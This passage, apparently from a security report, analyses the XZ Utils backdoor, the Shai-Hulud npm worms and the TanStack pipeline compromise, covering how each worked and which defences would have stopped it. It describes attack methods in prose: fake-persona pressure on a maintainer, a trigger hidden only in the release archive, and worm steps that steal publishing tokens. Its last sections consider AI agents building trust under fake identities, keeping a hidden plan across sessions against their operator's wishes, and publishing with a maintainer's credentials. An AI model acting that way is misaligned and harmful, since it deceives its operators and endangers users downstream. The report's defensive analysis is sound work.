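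Some agents, however, have access to the build. An agent that can change a project's build instructions can run its own code on the build machine. The change is visible in the repository, and it affects only builds that use the changed instructions if the build platform discards the machine afterwards and shares nothing between builds. On a permanent build server, the effect could last longer. SLSA's strictest build grade therefore requires that one build cannot influence the environment of the next. A company might also give an agent administrative access to its build servers, perhaps to repair failed builds, and the agent would then have nearly the same access as the SolarWinds intruders.

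In the most ordinary case, a maintainer builds packages on a personal computer and runs a coding agent under the same account. An unrestricted agent can change files during a build without changing the repository. If it can also use the maintainer's publishing credential, it doesn't need to interfere with the build.

Whether a rebuild exposes tampering depends on what the agent altered. If it altered the build instructions in the repository, a rebuilder who follows them will reproduce the alteration. Solarin and colleagues partly avoided this by using each registry's standard build commands instead of the project's own pipeline, but their tool then failed on many packages that need special steps. If the agent altered files only on the maintainer's computer, a clean rebuild will produce a different package. Rebuilding should work best in this case, but only about one in four npm packages without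 provenance currently matches its source when an outsider rebuilds it, so a mismatch would not stand out.

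## XZ Utils, 2024: a trusted maintainer who planted a backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools. Linux distributions use it to unpack source code and software packages, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009. Somebody using the name "Jia Tan" did useful unpaid work on the project until Collin shared control of it. This gave Jia Tan power similar to what the SolarWinds intruders gained by breaking into a company's build server.

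### From first patch to release rights

Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan then sent more patches that look harmless even in hindsight, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

In April 2022 someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's patches. In May someone using the name "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised and said that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Kumar replied that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand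 over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) also describes them as likely puppet accounts, though it reports finding no direct links between the accounts. The inference that one person or group ran them all is based on their timing and lack of any other history.

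By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes. Cox's timeline puts Jia Tan's first release in March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022.

Other projects also relied on Jia Tan's status as a maintainer. Google's OSS-Fuzz service automatically tests open-source programs for errors. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan became XZ's main contact there, with Collin's approval, and later asked the service to leave one new feature out of its tests. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed maintainer with a record of contributions, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

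A contributor called "Hans Jansen" had proposed that feature in June 2023 as a small speed improvement, and the backdoor later depended on it. Przymus and Durieux could not tell whether the proposal was honest, but Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt a backdoored version.

### The backdoored releases and their discovery

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository, disguised as test data, and version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Where the backdoor worked, it let anyone with a particular private key run commands on a server without logging in. It did this through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it in a way that loads XZ's library.

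Within days, users of Gentoo, another distribution, reported crashes, which seem to have come from an ordinary bug in the new feature. Reports of memory errors in Red Hat's distributions followed, and the backdoor itself had caused those. On 9 March Jia Tan published version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor and a misleading explanation of the fix.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, up from 0.3 seconds. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, just under five weeks after the first backdoored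 release.

Neither Lins and colleagues nor Przymus and Durieux found evidence that anyone had used the backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Lins and colleagues suspect a sophisticated organisation with stable funding, but they infer this from the length and complexity of the operation.

### How close it came to wide deployment

The backdoored versions mostly reached test editions and distributions that update continuously. Debian's notice, *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024), said no stable release was known to be affected, but the testing, unstable and experimental editions had contained compromised packages. Red Hat's *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* told people to stop using Rawhide, Fedora's development edition, immediately. Some Fedora 40 testers might also have received version 5.6.0, but the exploit did not appear to work there. Red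 Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* said no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial product, was affected.

AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory* also lists Kali Linux as affected from 26 to 29 March, and openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS from 7 to 28 March. Arch Linux and NixOS also distributed a backdoored version, but the backdoor was inactive on both.

On the day Freund reported the backdoor, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. Przymus and Durieux think that Jia Tan timed the attack for the next releases of Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Without Freund's report, the backdoor would probably have entered at least one stable distribution within months, although this depends on decisions that the distributions never had to make.

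It is harder to say how long the backdoor would have lasted. Debian developer Otto Kekalainen argues in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that without the slowdown it would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years. But the memory errors had already attracted attention. OpenSSH also loaded XZ's library only through systemd, whose developers had merged a change on 5 March that would have removed this link in later versions. They were reducing dependencies for unrelated reasons. Cox's timeline mentions speculation that the coming change made the attacker hurry.

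### The gap between the repository and the release archive

Many open-source projects publish each release as an archive, a compressed file of source code that distributions use to build their packages. GitHub can generate this file directly from the repository, but maintainers often upload their own version with extra files that make the program easier to build on different systems. The two versions can therefore differ for good reasons.

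Jia Tan used this difference to split the backdoor between the repository and the uploaded archive. The repository contained the main part, hidden in files that looked like compressed test data. Only the archive contained the altered build script, which extracted that code and added it to the finished library. Collin confirmed this in *xz backdoor*, a statement published under his username (Larhzu, 2024). He wrote that the files in the repository were harmless without the altered script, which had never been there. Anyone who built XZ from the repository therefore got a clean library.

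A reviewer of the repository could still have questioned the test files, but they were easy to overlook. XZ needs damaged and unusual compressed files to test its error handling, and a project note written long before Jia Tan arrived explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no source code. According to Kekalainen, the suspicious change added test data that no test used, which only another XZ developer was likely to notice.

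Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra build script, but among many other extra files. When Kekalainen compared the two for a later, clean release, one generated script alone had more than 26,000 lines. He concluded that a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have found the backdoor. A specialist might have noticed that a version number in the altered script was too high.

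Jia Tan signed both archives with valid signatures. SolarWinds had signed a program without knowing that it contained malicious code, but in this case the attacker was the signer, so even a perfectly protected signing key would not have stopped the attack.

### What might have stopped it

Building from the repository would have disabled the backdoor as Jia Tan designed it. Arch Linux switched to this method for XZ on 28 March. On Debian's mailing list, Vincent Bernat doubted that it would have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan could have put the trigger in the repository. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a participant who signed as Ted replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed sooner. Jia Tan had evidently thought it worth the trouble to keep the trigger out of the repository. Ted was unsure how much the extra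 testing would have helped with XZ, which had very few developers.

Bernat seems right that a determined attacker could have adapted, but doing so would have been riskier. The trigger would have been in the project's permanent history, and anyone who built the repository on a targeted system would have run it.

The change is also hard to make everywhere. Lins and colleagues checked about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 used the automatically generated archive. NixOS has a circular dependency, because building XZ from the repository requires a tool that itself needs XZ. Some projects have since tried to make the uploaded archives easier to check. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues that people could then spend their auditing time on the repository, where it would be more useful.

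A rule requiring two people for each release would have exposed the altered build script if the second person had independently recreated the archive and compared the results. Approval alone would probably not have stopped the release, since Collin trusted Jia Tan. A rule about merging changes would not have covered the script, because it never entered the repository.

On 28 February, Jia Tan wrote a change with a tiny error that disabled a security feature, and the repository lists Collin as the committer. Tukaani, the small project behind XZ, later reviewed the commits and found no sign that anyone had forged a committer's name, so Collin probably accepted the change himself and missed the error.

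A two-person rule also fails if one attacker controls both accounts. Lins and colleagues suggest checking people's identities before making them maintainers. Debian developers already do something similar when they meet and inspect identity documents before vouching for one another's signing keys. But attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and revealing maintainers' identities could endanger those who work on privacy software in some countries.

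Better support for Collin would have addressed the first weakness the attackers exploited. Lins and colleagues argue that adequately funded maintainers would have more time for reviews, less reason to give sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and less temptation to accept a bribe. This is plausible, but money alone might not have changed the outcome, because Collin needed help and for two years Jia Tan was apparently the best help available. An established second maintainer would have made the pressure campaign much less persuasive.

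XZ got one only after the attack, when a long-standing contributor from Gentoo took on the role. Collin also had to recheck almost three years of commits, eight of which proved malicious. He published clean releases on 29 May 2024.

### The dispute over reproducible builds

An ordinary rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so Lins and colleagues conclude that distributions must also check that they are building from the right source.

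Julien Malka, a NixOS developer, thinks a modified version of the method could have worked. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025), he proposes building XZ twice, once from the uploaded archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. They should be identical, because the archive's extra files normally have no effect on the finished library. Reviewers would not have to read thousands of lines of generated scripts, because only differences that affect the result matter.

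Malka tested the idea on version 5.6.1, and the two libraries matched because the backdoor checked for a Debian or Fedora build and did nothing on NixOS. When he changed the build settings to activate it, the backdoored library was 48 kilobytes larger than the other. He acknowledges in a footnote that NixOS would not have discovered the backdoor without this change.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the title. If Debian or Fedora had routinely built XZ both ways, under their normal build conditions, the comparison would very probably have revealed a difference before any release reached users. The comparison also requires the package to be reproducible. Malka checked 17 versions of NixOS's package collection from 2017 to 2023, and XZ was reproducible in all of them. Like any rebuild, the comparison would have missed a trigger in the repository itself.

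Reproducible builds were useful after the discovery. Debian had built other packages on machines where the backdoored XZ was installed, so it needed to know whether those packages were safe. Vagrant Cascadian rebuilt some recent security updates, and Reproducible Builds reported that every one he tested matched Debian's copy exactly. Patrakov (2024) compared Arch Linux's suspect package with its replacement, found the same machine instructions in both, and concluded that Arch had probably not been affected.

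### Whether an AI agent could do the same

The operation lasted two years and five months. Somebody using the name Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users and managed releases. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up more of Jia Tan's work than program code. Such work earned trust without attracting close scrutiny, and they suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation for some of it. They predict that language models will make this kind of trust-building easier.

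AI agents can already do much of the visible work. They write a substantial share of public pull requests, and most of Jia Tan's contributions were routine. Judging from how agents work, the operation's length may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. It consisted of many small tasks with gaps between them, so an agent would not have to run continuously for two years if its harness kept notes and restarted it for each task. An AI agent used fake identities in a UK test in July 2026, but there seems to be no public case of one pursuing a hidden aim under several identities for years. Capable coding agents have hardly existed long enough for anyone to know whether they could.

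Unlike Jia Tan, an agent acting against its operator's wishes would have to preserve its plan between sessions, probably in notes or files that the operator could read, and the plan would have to survive whenever the operator changed the model. If the agent were working for a human attacker, the attacker could keep the plan and give the agent only the routine work.

Agents that don't need to earn trust are a more immediate concern. Jia Tan took almost 17 months to go from a first patch to the release in March 2023. A coding agent that runs under a maintainer's account and can use their publishing credentials has the same authority on its first day. If it also prepares the release archive, the maintainer may never look at the files in it that aren't in the repository.

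Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated contributions to the tool that made them, so that the account behind them doesn't gain an undeserved reputation. This would help only where the automation is visible, and an attacker would have good reason to hide it.

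## The Shai-Hulud worms, 2025 and 2026: packages that spread by stolen publishing rights

In September 2025, a worm took little more than a week to gain publishing rights over nearly 200 packages, by stealing credentials from people who already had those rights. Jia Tan had worked for almost 17 months to get similar rights over one program. The worm left stolen data in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the *Dune* novels, and researchers gave the worm the same name. Related worms have hit the npm registry many times since.

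### How the worms spread

An outbreak starts with one hijacked account or pipeline. In September 2025 the attackers may have used emails that imitated npm and asked developers to update their login settings, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They then released a poisoned version of a genuine package. Public advisories describe what happens next:

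1. A developer's computer or a build machine installs the poisoned version. During installation, npm runs a script that came with the package. Many honest packages also have such scripts, for example to compile a component for the user's computer.
2. The script starts the worm, which searches the machine for credentials, including npm publishing tokens and passwords for GitHub and cloud services.
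3. The worm sends the attackers what it finds.
4. If it has found a usable publishing token, it logs in to npm as the token's owner, looks up which packages that person can release, and publishes a new version of each with a copy of itself inside.
5. Other machines install those versions, and the cycle repeats.

The attackers don't have to direct any of these steps. Victims often see nothing wrong, because the poisoned package still does its normal job. In the August 2026 version, called ChainDrop, the installation finished without errors or warnings while the worm ran in the background, according to Unit 42.

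### A worm without a model

Shai-Hulud follows a fixed program, and no language model chooses its steps, so it isn't an AI agent. It otherwise fits the earlier definition of self-propagation, because each copy contains everything it needs to make the next one, and the new copies run on machines the attackers may not know about.

The worms also show that npm can carry a program as large as a simple harness. ChainDrop's main file was 727 kilobytes, and the main file in a version from April 2026 was 11.7 megabytes, according to Unit 42. Unlike a harness, though, Shai-Hulud could run without access to a model.

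The worm needed to run on a machine where it could find a publishing credential. A coding agent on a maintainer's computer often has access to one. However, no one has reported an AI agent copying its own harness to another machine in any of these outbreaks. Unit 42 thought, with moderate confidence, that a language model had helped write a script in the September 2025 worm, because of the script's comments and emojis. Later versions changed the settings of AI coding tools so that opening an infected project could restart the worm.

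An agent can also start an infection by accident, by installing a package. Bloom Security found that AI agents at large enterprises installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, as Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*.

### Thirteen months of outbreaks

The table lists the main outbreaks. Several groups were probably responsible, because anyone could reuse the worm's source code after somebody published it on 12 May 2026.

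| Date | First or main target | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | @ctrl/tinycolor, a widely used package | 180 to 195 packages; some trackers said over 500 |
| November 2025 | Many maintainers' accounts | Over 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories, from about 350 users |
| 22 April 2026 | The command-line version of Bitwarden, a password manager | One npm package, plus other software from the security company Checkmarx |
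| 29 April 2026 | SAP's tools for developers | 4 packages |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack, a set of web-development libraries | 169 npm packages and 373 versions by the end of the day |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV, a set of charting libraries | 323 packages and 639 versions in about an hour |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat's cloud services | At least 32 packages |
| 4 August 2026 (ChainDrop) | keyv, a data-storage library | 444 to 868 packages, depending on the tracker |
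| Early September 2026 | Four npm releases | 4 packages |
| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake, a cloud service for AI applications | 1 package |

Sources disagree about how many packages the first outbreak compromised. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) both give a figure of over 500. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day as CISA's alert, reported that researchers had found just over 180. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so the higher figure probably counts each release as a package.

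The November worm ran before installation finished rather than after, which Unit 42 says greatly increased the number of machines it reached. If it couldn't steal any credentials or find a way to send them out, it tried to delete the user's files. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a Western Australian government advisory, also described it as a destructive variant that spread through hijacked maintainers' accounts.

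ChainDrop involved the most popular packages. It began when attackers took over a keyv maintainer's GitHub account, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). They added malicious files directly to the project's main branch and immediately published a release. The worm then spread to packages from unrelated publishers, including some associated with the delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik.

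Estimates of ChainDrop's size vary too. The security company StepSecurity counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, according to BTW Media. Its competitor Aikido counted at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Timing alone can't explain the difference, because a later count of the same releases should be higher for both packages and versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* seems to report the number of versions as the number of packages.

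The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline measure how popular the packages normally are and give little indication of how many machines the worm infected. Unit 42 detected it running in 10 separate environments and found 453 public repositories, all under five accounts, that matched its method of storing stolen data. These counts are minimums, because no single company can see every infection.

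### What ended the outbreaks

The worms depended on publishing tokens stored on developers' machines, on npm running installation scripts automatically, and on automatic updates. Many projects accept any newer compatible version of a library, so their next build could fetch a malicious release without anyone choosing to update.

The npm registry could stop the spread by removing the compromised package versions. GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the first worm on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. GitHub removed the compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The security company Socket made the attack public on 15 September.

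Later outbreaks became public within hours. The first malicious ChainDrop releases appeared on 4 August, and *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) had reported on them by 14:06 UTC that day. Microsoft published a technical analysis before midnight. In October, Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) at 02:54 UTC, apparently on the day of the malicious release.

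Tensorlake's source code had contained malicious files for much longer. Someone had added them to the main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). The project's own release pipeline published them the next day. Security companies routinely scan new npm releases, which may explain why people noticed the release so much faster than the change in the repository.

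Removing a package doesn't recover the credentials the worm has already stolen or clean a company's internal copies. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the incident-response company Sygnia has worked with victims who used their own poisoned packages internally and risked infecting rebuilt systems with them. Sygnia advises rebuilding the pipeline from trusted sources.

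Cancelling a stolen token can be risky. The Tensorlake version of the worm repeatedly checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and if the owner cancelled it, the worm would run further code, probably to destroy data. Victims therefore need to disconnect or clean the infected machine before cancelling the token. Microsoft recommends replacing credentials from a computer known to be clean.

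### Shorter-lived tokens and stronger logins

After the first worm, GitHub made publishing tokens expire sooner. Tokens could previously last indefinitely. New ones last seven days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Shorter lifetimes make old tokens left in forgotten files useless, but they hardly affect a worm that finds a fresh one. The AntV attackers needed only about an hour to publish 639 versions.

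Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is a more direct obstacle. GitHub also planned to move the many maintainers who used one-time codes to FIDO, a standard for security keys and similar devices. A fake website can trick a person into typing in a one-time code, but a security key won't work on a site with the wrong address. According to GitHub, since June 2026 npm has also blocked influential accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react.

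These measures protect the login, but a token may let its holder publish without logging in. Microsoft reports that ChainDrop checked whether the tokens it found could bypass two-factor authentication. In July 2026 GitHub announced that it was phasing out such tokens, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, seems the strongest of the changes to publishing rights. A pipeline can upload a new version, but npm doesn't release it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A worm with only a token couldn't release a version on its own, and neither could an AI agent that can't use the maintainer's second factor. The maintainer might still approve a poisoned version without examining it. Staged publishing is also optional, so it protects only the projects that turn it on.

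### Trusted publishing and the flaw reported in October 2026

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. If every maintainer used it and deleted their old tokens, a typical Shai-Hulud worm would find much less to steal.

Trusted publishing doesn't protect a project whose repository or pipeline the attackers already control. The first poisoned version of keyv went out through trusted publishing, according to the Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). Because the release came from the project's own pipeline, it had valid provenance, as the malicious TanStack packages had in May. In the Red Hat attack, too, someone used an employee's GitHub account to add code without review, and the pipeline then published it. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have kept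 the keyv attackers out of the main branch, provided the hijacked account couldn't turn that requirement off.

Unlike the earlier releases, many of ChainDrop's later ones had no matching change in any repository, because the worm had used stolen tokens to alter the published packages directly. Trusted publishing could have prevented many of these releases, and comparing each package with its source would have exposed them.

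In October 2026 Adebayo reported a flaw in npm's version of trusted publishing. Bloom Security, which named the flaw SlugFest, had found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. A name can pass to somebody else, for example after the original owner gives it up, so npm could trust an attacker's repository without the attacker having to steal any credential.

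Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, and says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. The vulnerable packages had far fewer downloads than those that ChainDrop infected, and the flaw was in how npm recognised a repository, which npm could correct centrally. The flaw isn't a good reason to return to stored tokens, but it shows that a single mistake by the registry can expose many projects that have followed its advice. Robert, a technical blogger, makes the related criticism that trusted publishing concentrates risk in a few large pipeline providers.

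### Installation scripts and waiting periods

Version 12 of npm's installation program, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs scripts from other people's packages unless the user allows them. GitHub (2026) had announced the change a month earlier, along with a block on some less obvious ways a package can run code during installation. A competing program, pnpm, stopped running such scripts by default in January 2025.

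ChainDrop still relied mainly on installation scripts less than four weeks after npm 12 came out, and Microsoft advised victims to upgrade. The Tensorlake version used an installation script in October. Presumably many machines still ran older versions of npm or had allowed scripts that their projects needed.

Blocking installation scripts also does not stop malicious code elsewhere in a package. In September 2026 attackers compromised the npm and PyPI packages of MemOS, a memory system for AI agents (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, calls the malware a worm and says it did not run until someone used the package normally. Blocking installation scripts would therefore not have stopped it, though a developer who installed the package and never ran it would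 have been safe. The malware may not be related to Shai-Hulud.

A waiting period gives others time to find a malicious release before it reaches a project. Since July 2026, GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. According to Robert, pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April, while npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default.

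A waiting period looks like the most useful protection a user can adopt against the fast outbreaks. Even a 24-hour wait would have kept the Tensorlake release, and probably most of the ChainDrop releases, out of most projects. It would not have helped against the XZ backdoor, which went undiscovered for almost five weeks.

Even if everybody waited before installing new releases, worms like these would probably still be found, because security companies examine releases without waiting for users to install them. Waiting would have been more likely to keep the XZ backdoor hidden, since Freund noticed it only because he was using a system that contained it.

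The registry's own automatic scanning has had mixed results. npm now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while a program checks it for malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four releases passed this check in September 2026 although they contained exactly the same worm as the AntV attack 111 days earlier. Aikido, which found them, argued that a scanner should not miss malware that security companies had been describing publicly for months.

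Scanning is harder than that example suggests. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages to npm each day, according to GitHub, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. A false-positive rate of 1% would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day, so a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts.

The two Shai-Hulud incidents since ChainDrop have been small, affecting four packages in September and one in October. The new defences may be part of the reason, but most of them were already available when ChainDrop spread to hundreds of packages, and two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

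### How well the worms stayed hidden

On an individual machine, the worms were fairly well hidden. The package worked, the installation seemed normal, and on developers' computers the malicious process kept running in the background. New versions appeared under the real maintainer's name and usually looked like minor updates.

The worms were conspicuous in the registry. Hundreds of unrelated packages received unexpected updates within hours, often with no change to their source code. Some of the added files were far larger than the packages' own code. The worms also put stolen data in public repositories, which anyone could find by searching for descriptions such as "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again". The attackers apparently cared more about collecting credentials quickly than about staying hidden.

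ChainDrop's operators prepared more discreetly. Unit 42 found that they registered their internet addresses on 22 May, more than ten weeks before the first poisoned release. It also found unused code in the worm, designed to publish a single package through the trusted pipeline of one project, OpenSearch's JavaScript library. Unit 42 thought that detection tools focused on installation scripts could easily have missed this code. Nobody saw it run, so there is no evidence of how long it would have stayed hidden.

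Published evidence on slower attacks is limited. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. That campaign lasted over three years, but it wasn't a worm, and its 40,000 total downloads were far fewer than the hundreds of millions a week for the packages in ChainDrop. Socket reported the Tensorlake attack within hours even though it involved only one package, but that package contained a worm that security companies already knew well.

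## The TanStack compromise, May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a set of web-development libraries. Each version had genuine provenance, a signed record that correctly named TanStack's repository and release pipeline. The attackers had got their own code to run inside the pipeline without stealing a maintainer's password or an npm token. npm accepted the releases because TanStack had registered that pipeline for trusted publishing. The malware then spread like the other Shai-Hulud worms, to more than 170 packages according to SLSA.

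### How an outsider reached the release pipeline

The attackers never needed permission to change TanStack's code. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's security advisory, notes that they only had to make their own copy of the repository and change that, which anyone can do with a public project. They then opened a pull request and exploited three weaknesses:

- An automated workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the standing of the project's own code.
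- That workflow and the release pipeline shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds.
- Any code running in the release pipeline could get hold of its short-lived publishing token.

The attack needed all three, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*. GitHub normally makes a maintainer approve automated runs on a newcomer's pull request. This rule held back TanStack's ordinary tests, which nobody approved, but it didn't apply to the faulty workflow. After about 40 minutes the attackers removed their changes from the pull request and closed it. Their planted files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release pipeline. Another merge started a second run about a minute later. The first malicious packages appeared on npm at 19:20 UTC and the last at 19:26.

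TanStack says the attackers only recombined published research, although InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) calls the attack "sophisticated". TanStack also admits that it had never audited its workflows for the faulty pattern, although people had known for years that it was dangerous. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* argues that projects should never use this type of workflow.

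TanStack had no internal alerts that caught the attack; outside researchers found it. The post-mortem is inconsistent about which researcher was first, but according to its timeline, one of them published a detailed analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack couldn't remove most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. It could only mark them as unsafe and ask npm to delete them, which delayed their removal by hours.

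Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies the attack reached. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record begins with the name and hash of the artifact it describes. In the format that SLSA recommends, the record then has two parts. The first lists the type of build, the settings the project supplied, the settings the platform chose, and the source code and other inputs the build fetched. The second identifies the builder and the run. A record for the date library in the earlier example would therefore let a user look up the exact source revision and the pipeline that built the package.

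How much the user can trust the record depends on who could have written or influenced it. SLSA's *Build* defines a level zero, which has no requirements, and three levels above it.

| Build Level | What it requires | What it protects against | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a revision that isn't in the official repository | Anyone who could have written or changed the record |
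| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The platform and each developer who can influence the pipeline |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the project's build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders or people with stolen credentials | The platform |

The last column's entry for Level 1 is inferred from how trivial a Level 1 record is to forge. The entries for Levels 2 and 3 follow SLSA's own analysis of the TanStack attack. At Level 2 the platform signs the record, but the project's developers still control the build environment, so a developer who can influence the pipeline, or an outsider who gets code into it, can compromise the build.

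### Sigstore's part in the signing

SolarWinds had to guard a private signing key for years. Sigstore, a public signing service that npm uses for provenance, avoids this by issuing credentials that last only minutes. GitHub gives the running pipeline a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow. The signing program creates a temporary key and sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the temporary key to the pipeline's identity. The program then signs the provenance record and discards the key, and a public log keeps an entry that anyone can inspect.

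An intruder then has no permanent key to steal, but anyone who can use the token while it is valid can sign as the pipeline. The malicious code in TanStack's pipeline did this, and Fulcio could not detect that the request came from the wrong program. According to SLSA, the resulting records were indistinguishable from those on legitimate TanStack packages.

Anyone who verified the provenance of the malicious TanStack packages would have found the expected repository, workflow and branch. *Verified Builds*, a guide to signing and provenance, rightly warns that an attacker who compromises a pipeline will get a valid signature under the project's own identity. It also says that verifying provenance makes such a compromise visible, which is true when a package comes from the wrong repository or builder but was not true here.

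### Level 2 or Level 3

The malicious packages' provenance had valid signatures, but SLSA disputes several reports that it met Build Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a Level 3 platform would have blocked the route that the attackers used.

The SLSA project has an interest in showing that its highest build level didn't fail, so its claim needs checking against the standard. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November, six months before the attack, already required Level 3 platforms to isolate builds from one another and to prevent them from accessing signing secrets. It also listed poisoning of a shared cache among the threats that Level 3 addresses. TanStack's pipeline let an untrusted run affect a release and gave the release build access to the token used for signing. The project is therefore right that Level 3 didn't fail, contrary to the reports.

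The mistake is easy to make because a valid signature doesn't show which SLSA level the build platform meets. That depends on how the platform works, which the user has to know separately. The presentation *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests asking whether an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce a trusted record. TanStack's attackers could, so the platform fails the test. The test should be read narrowly, though, because a Level 3 platform would also sign an accurate record for a build that included a malicious library. Level 3 rules out a build job that can get the signing secret and make its own record.

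SLSA Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that ran outsiders' code, because SLSA doesn't assess whether a project's workflow settings are safe. Attackers can also exploit this weakness without touching a release. Google Cloud describes a group, UNC6780, that used it in some of its attacks between February and May 2026 to steal secrets from repositories and gain permission to change those repositories.

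To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project currently has to call a shared workflow instead of writing its own, and its users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. An AI agent with permission to edit the shared workflow could affect every project that relies on it.

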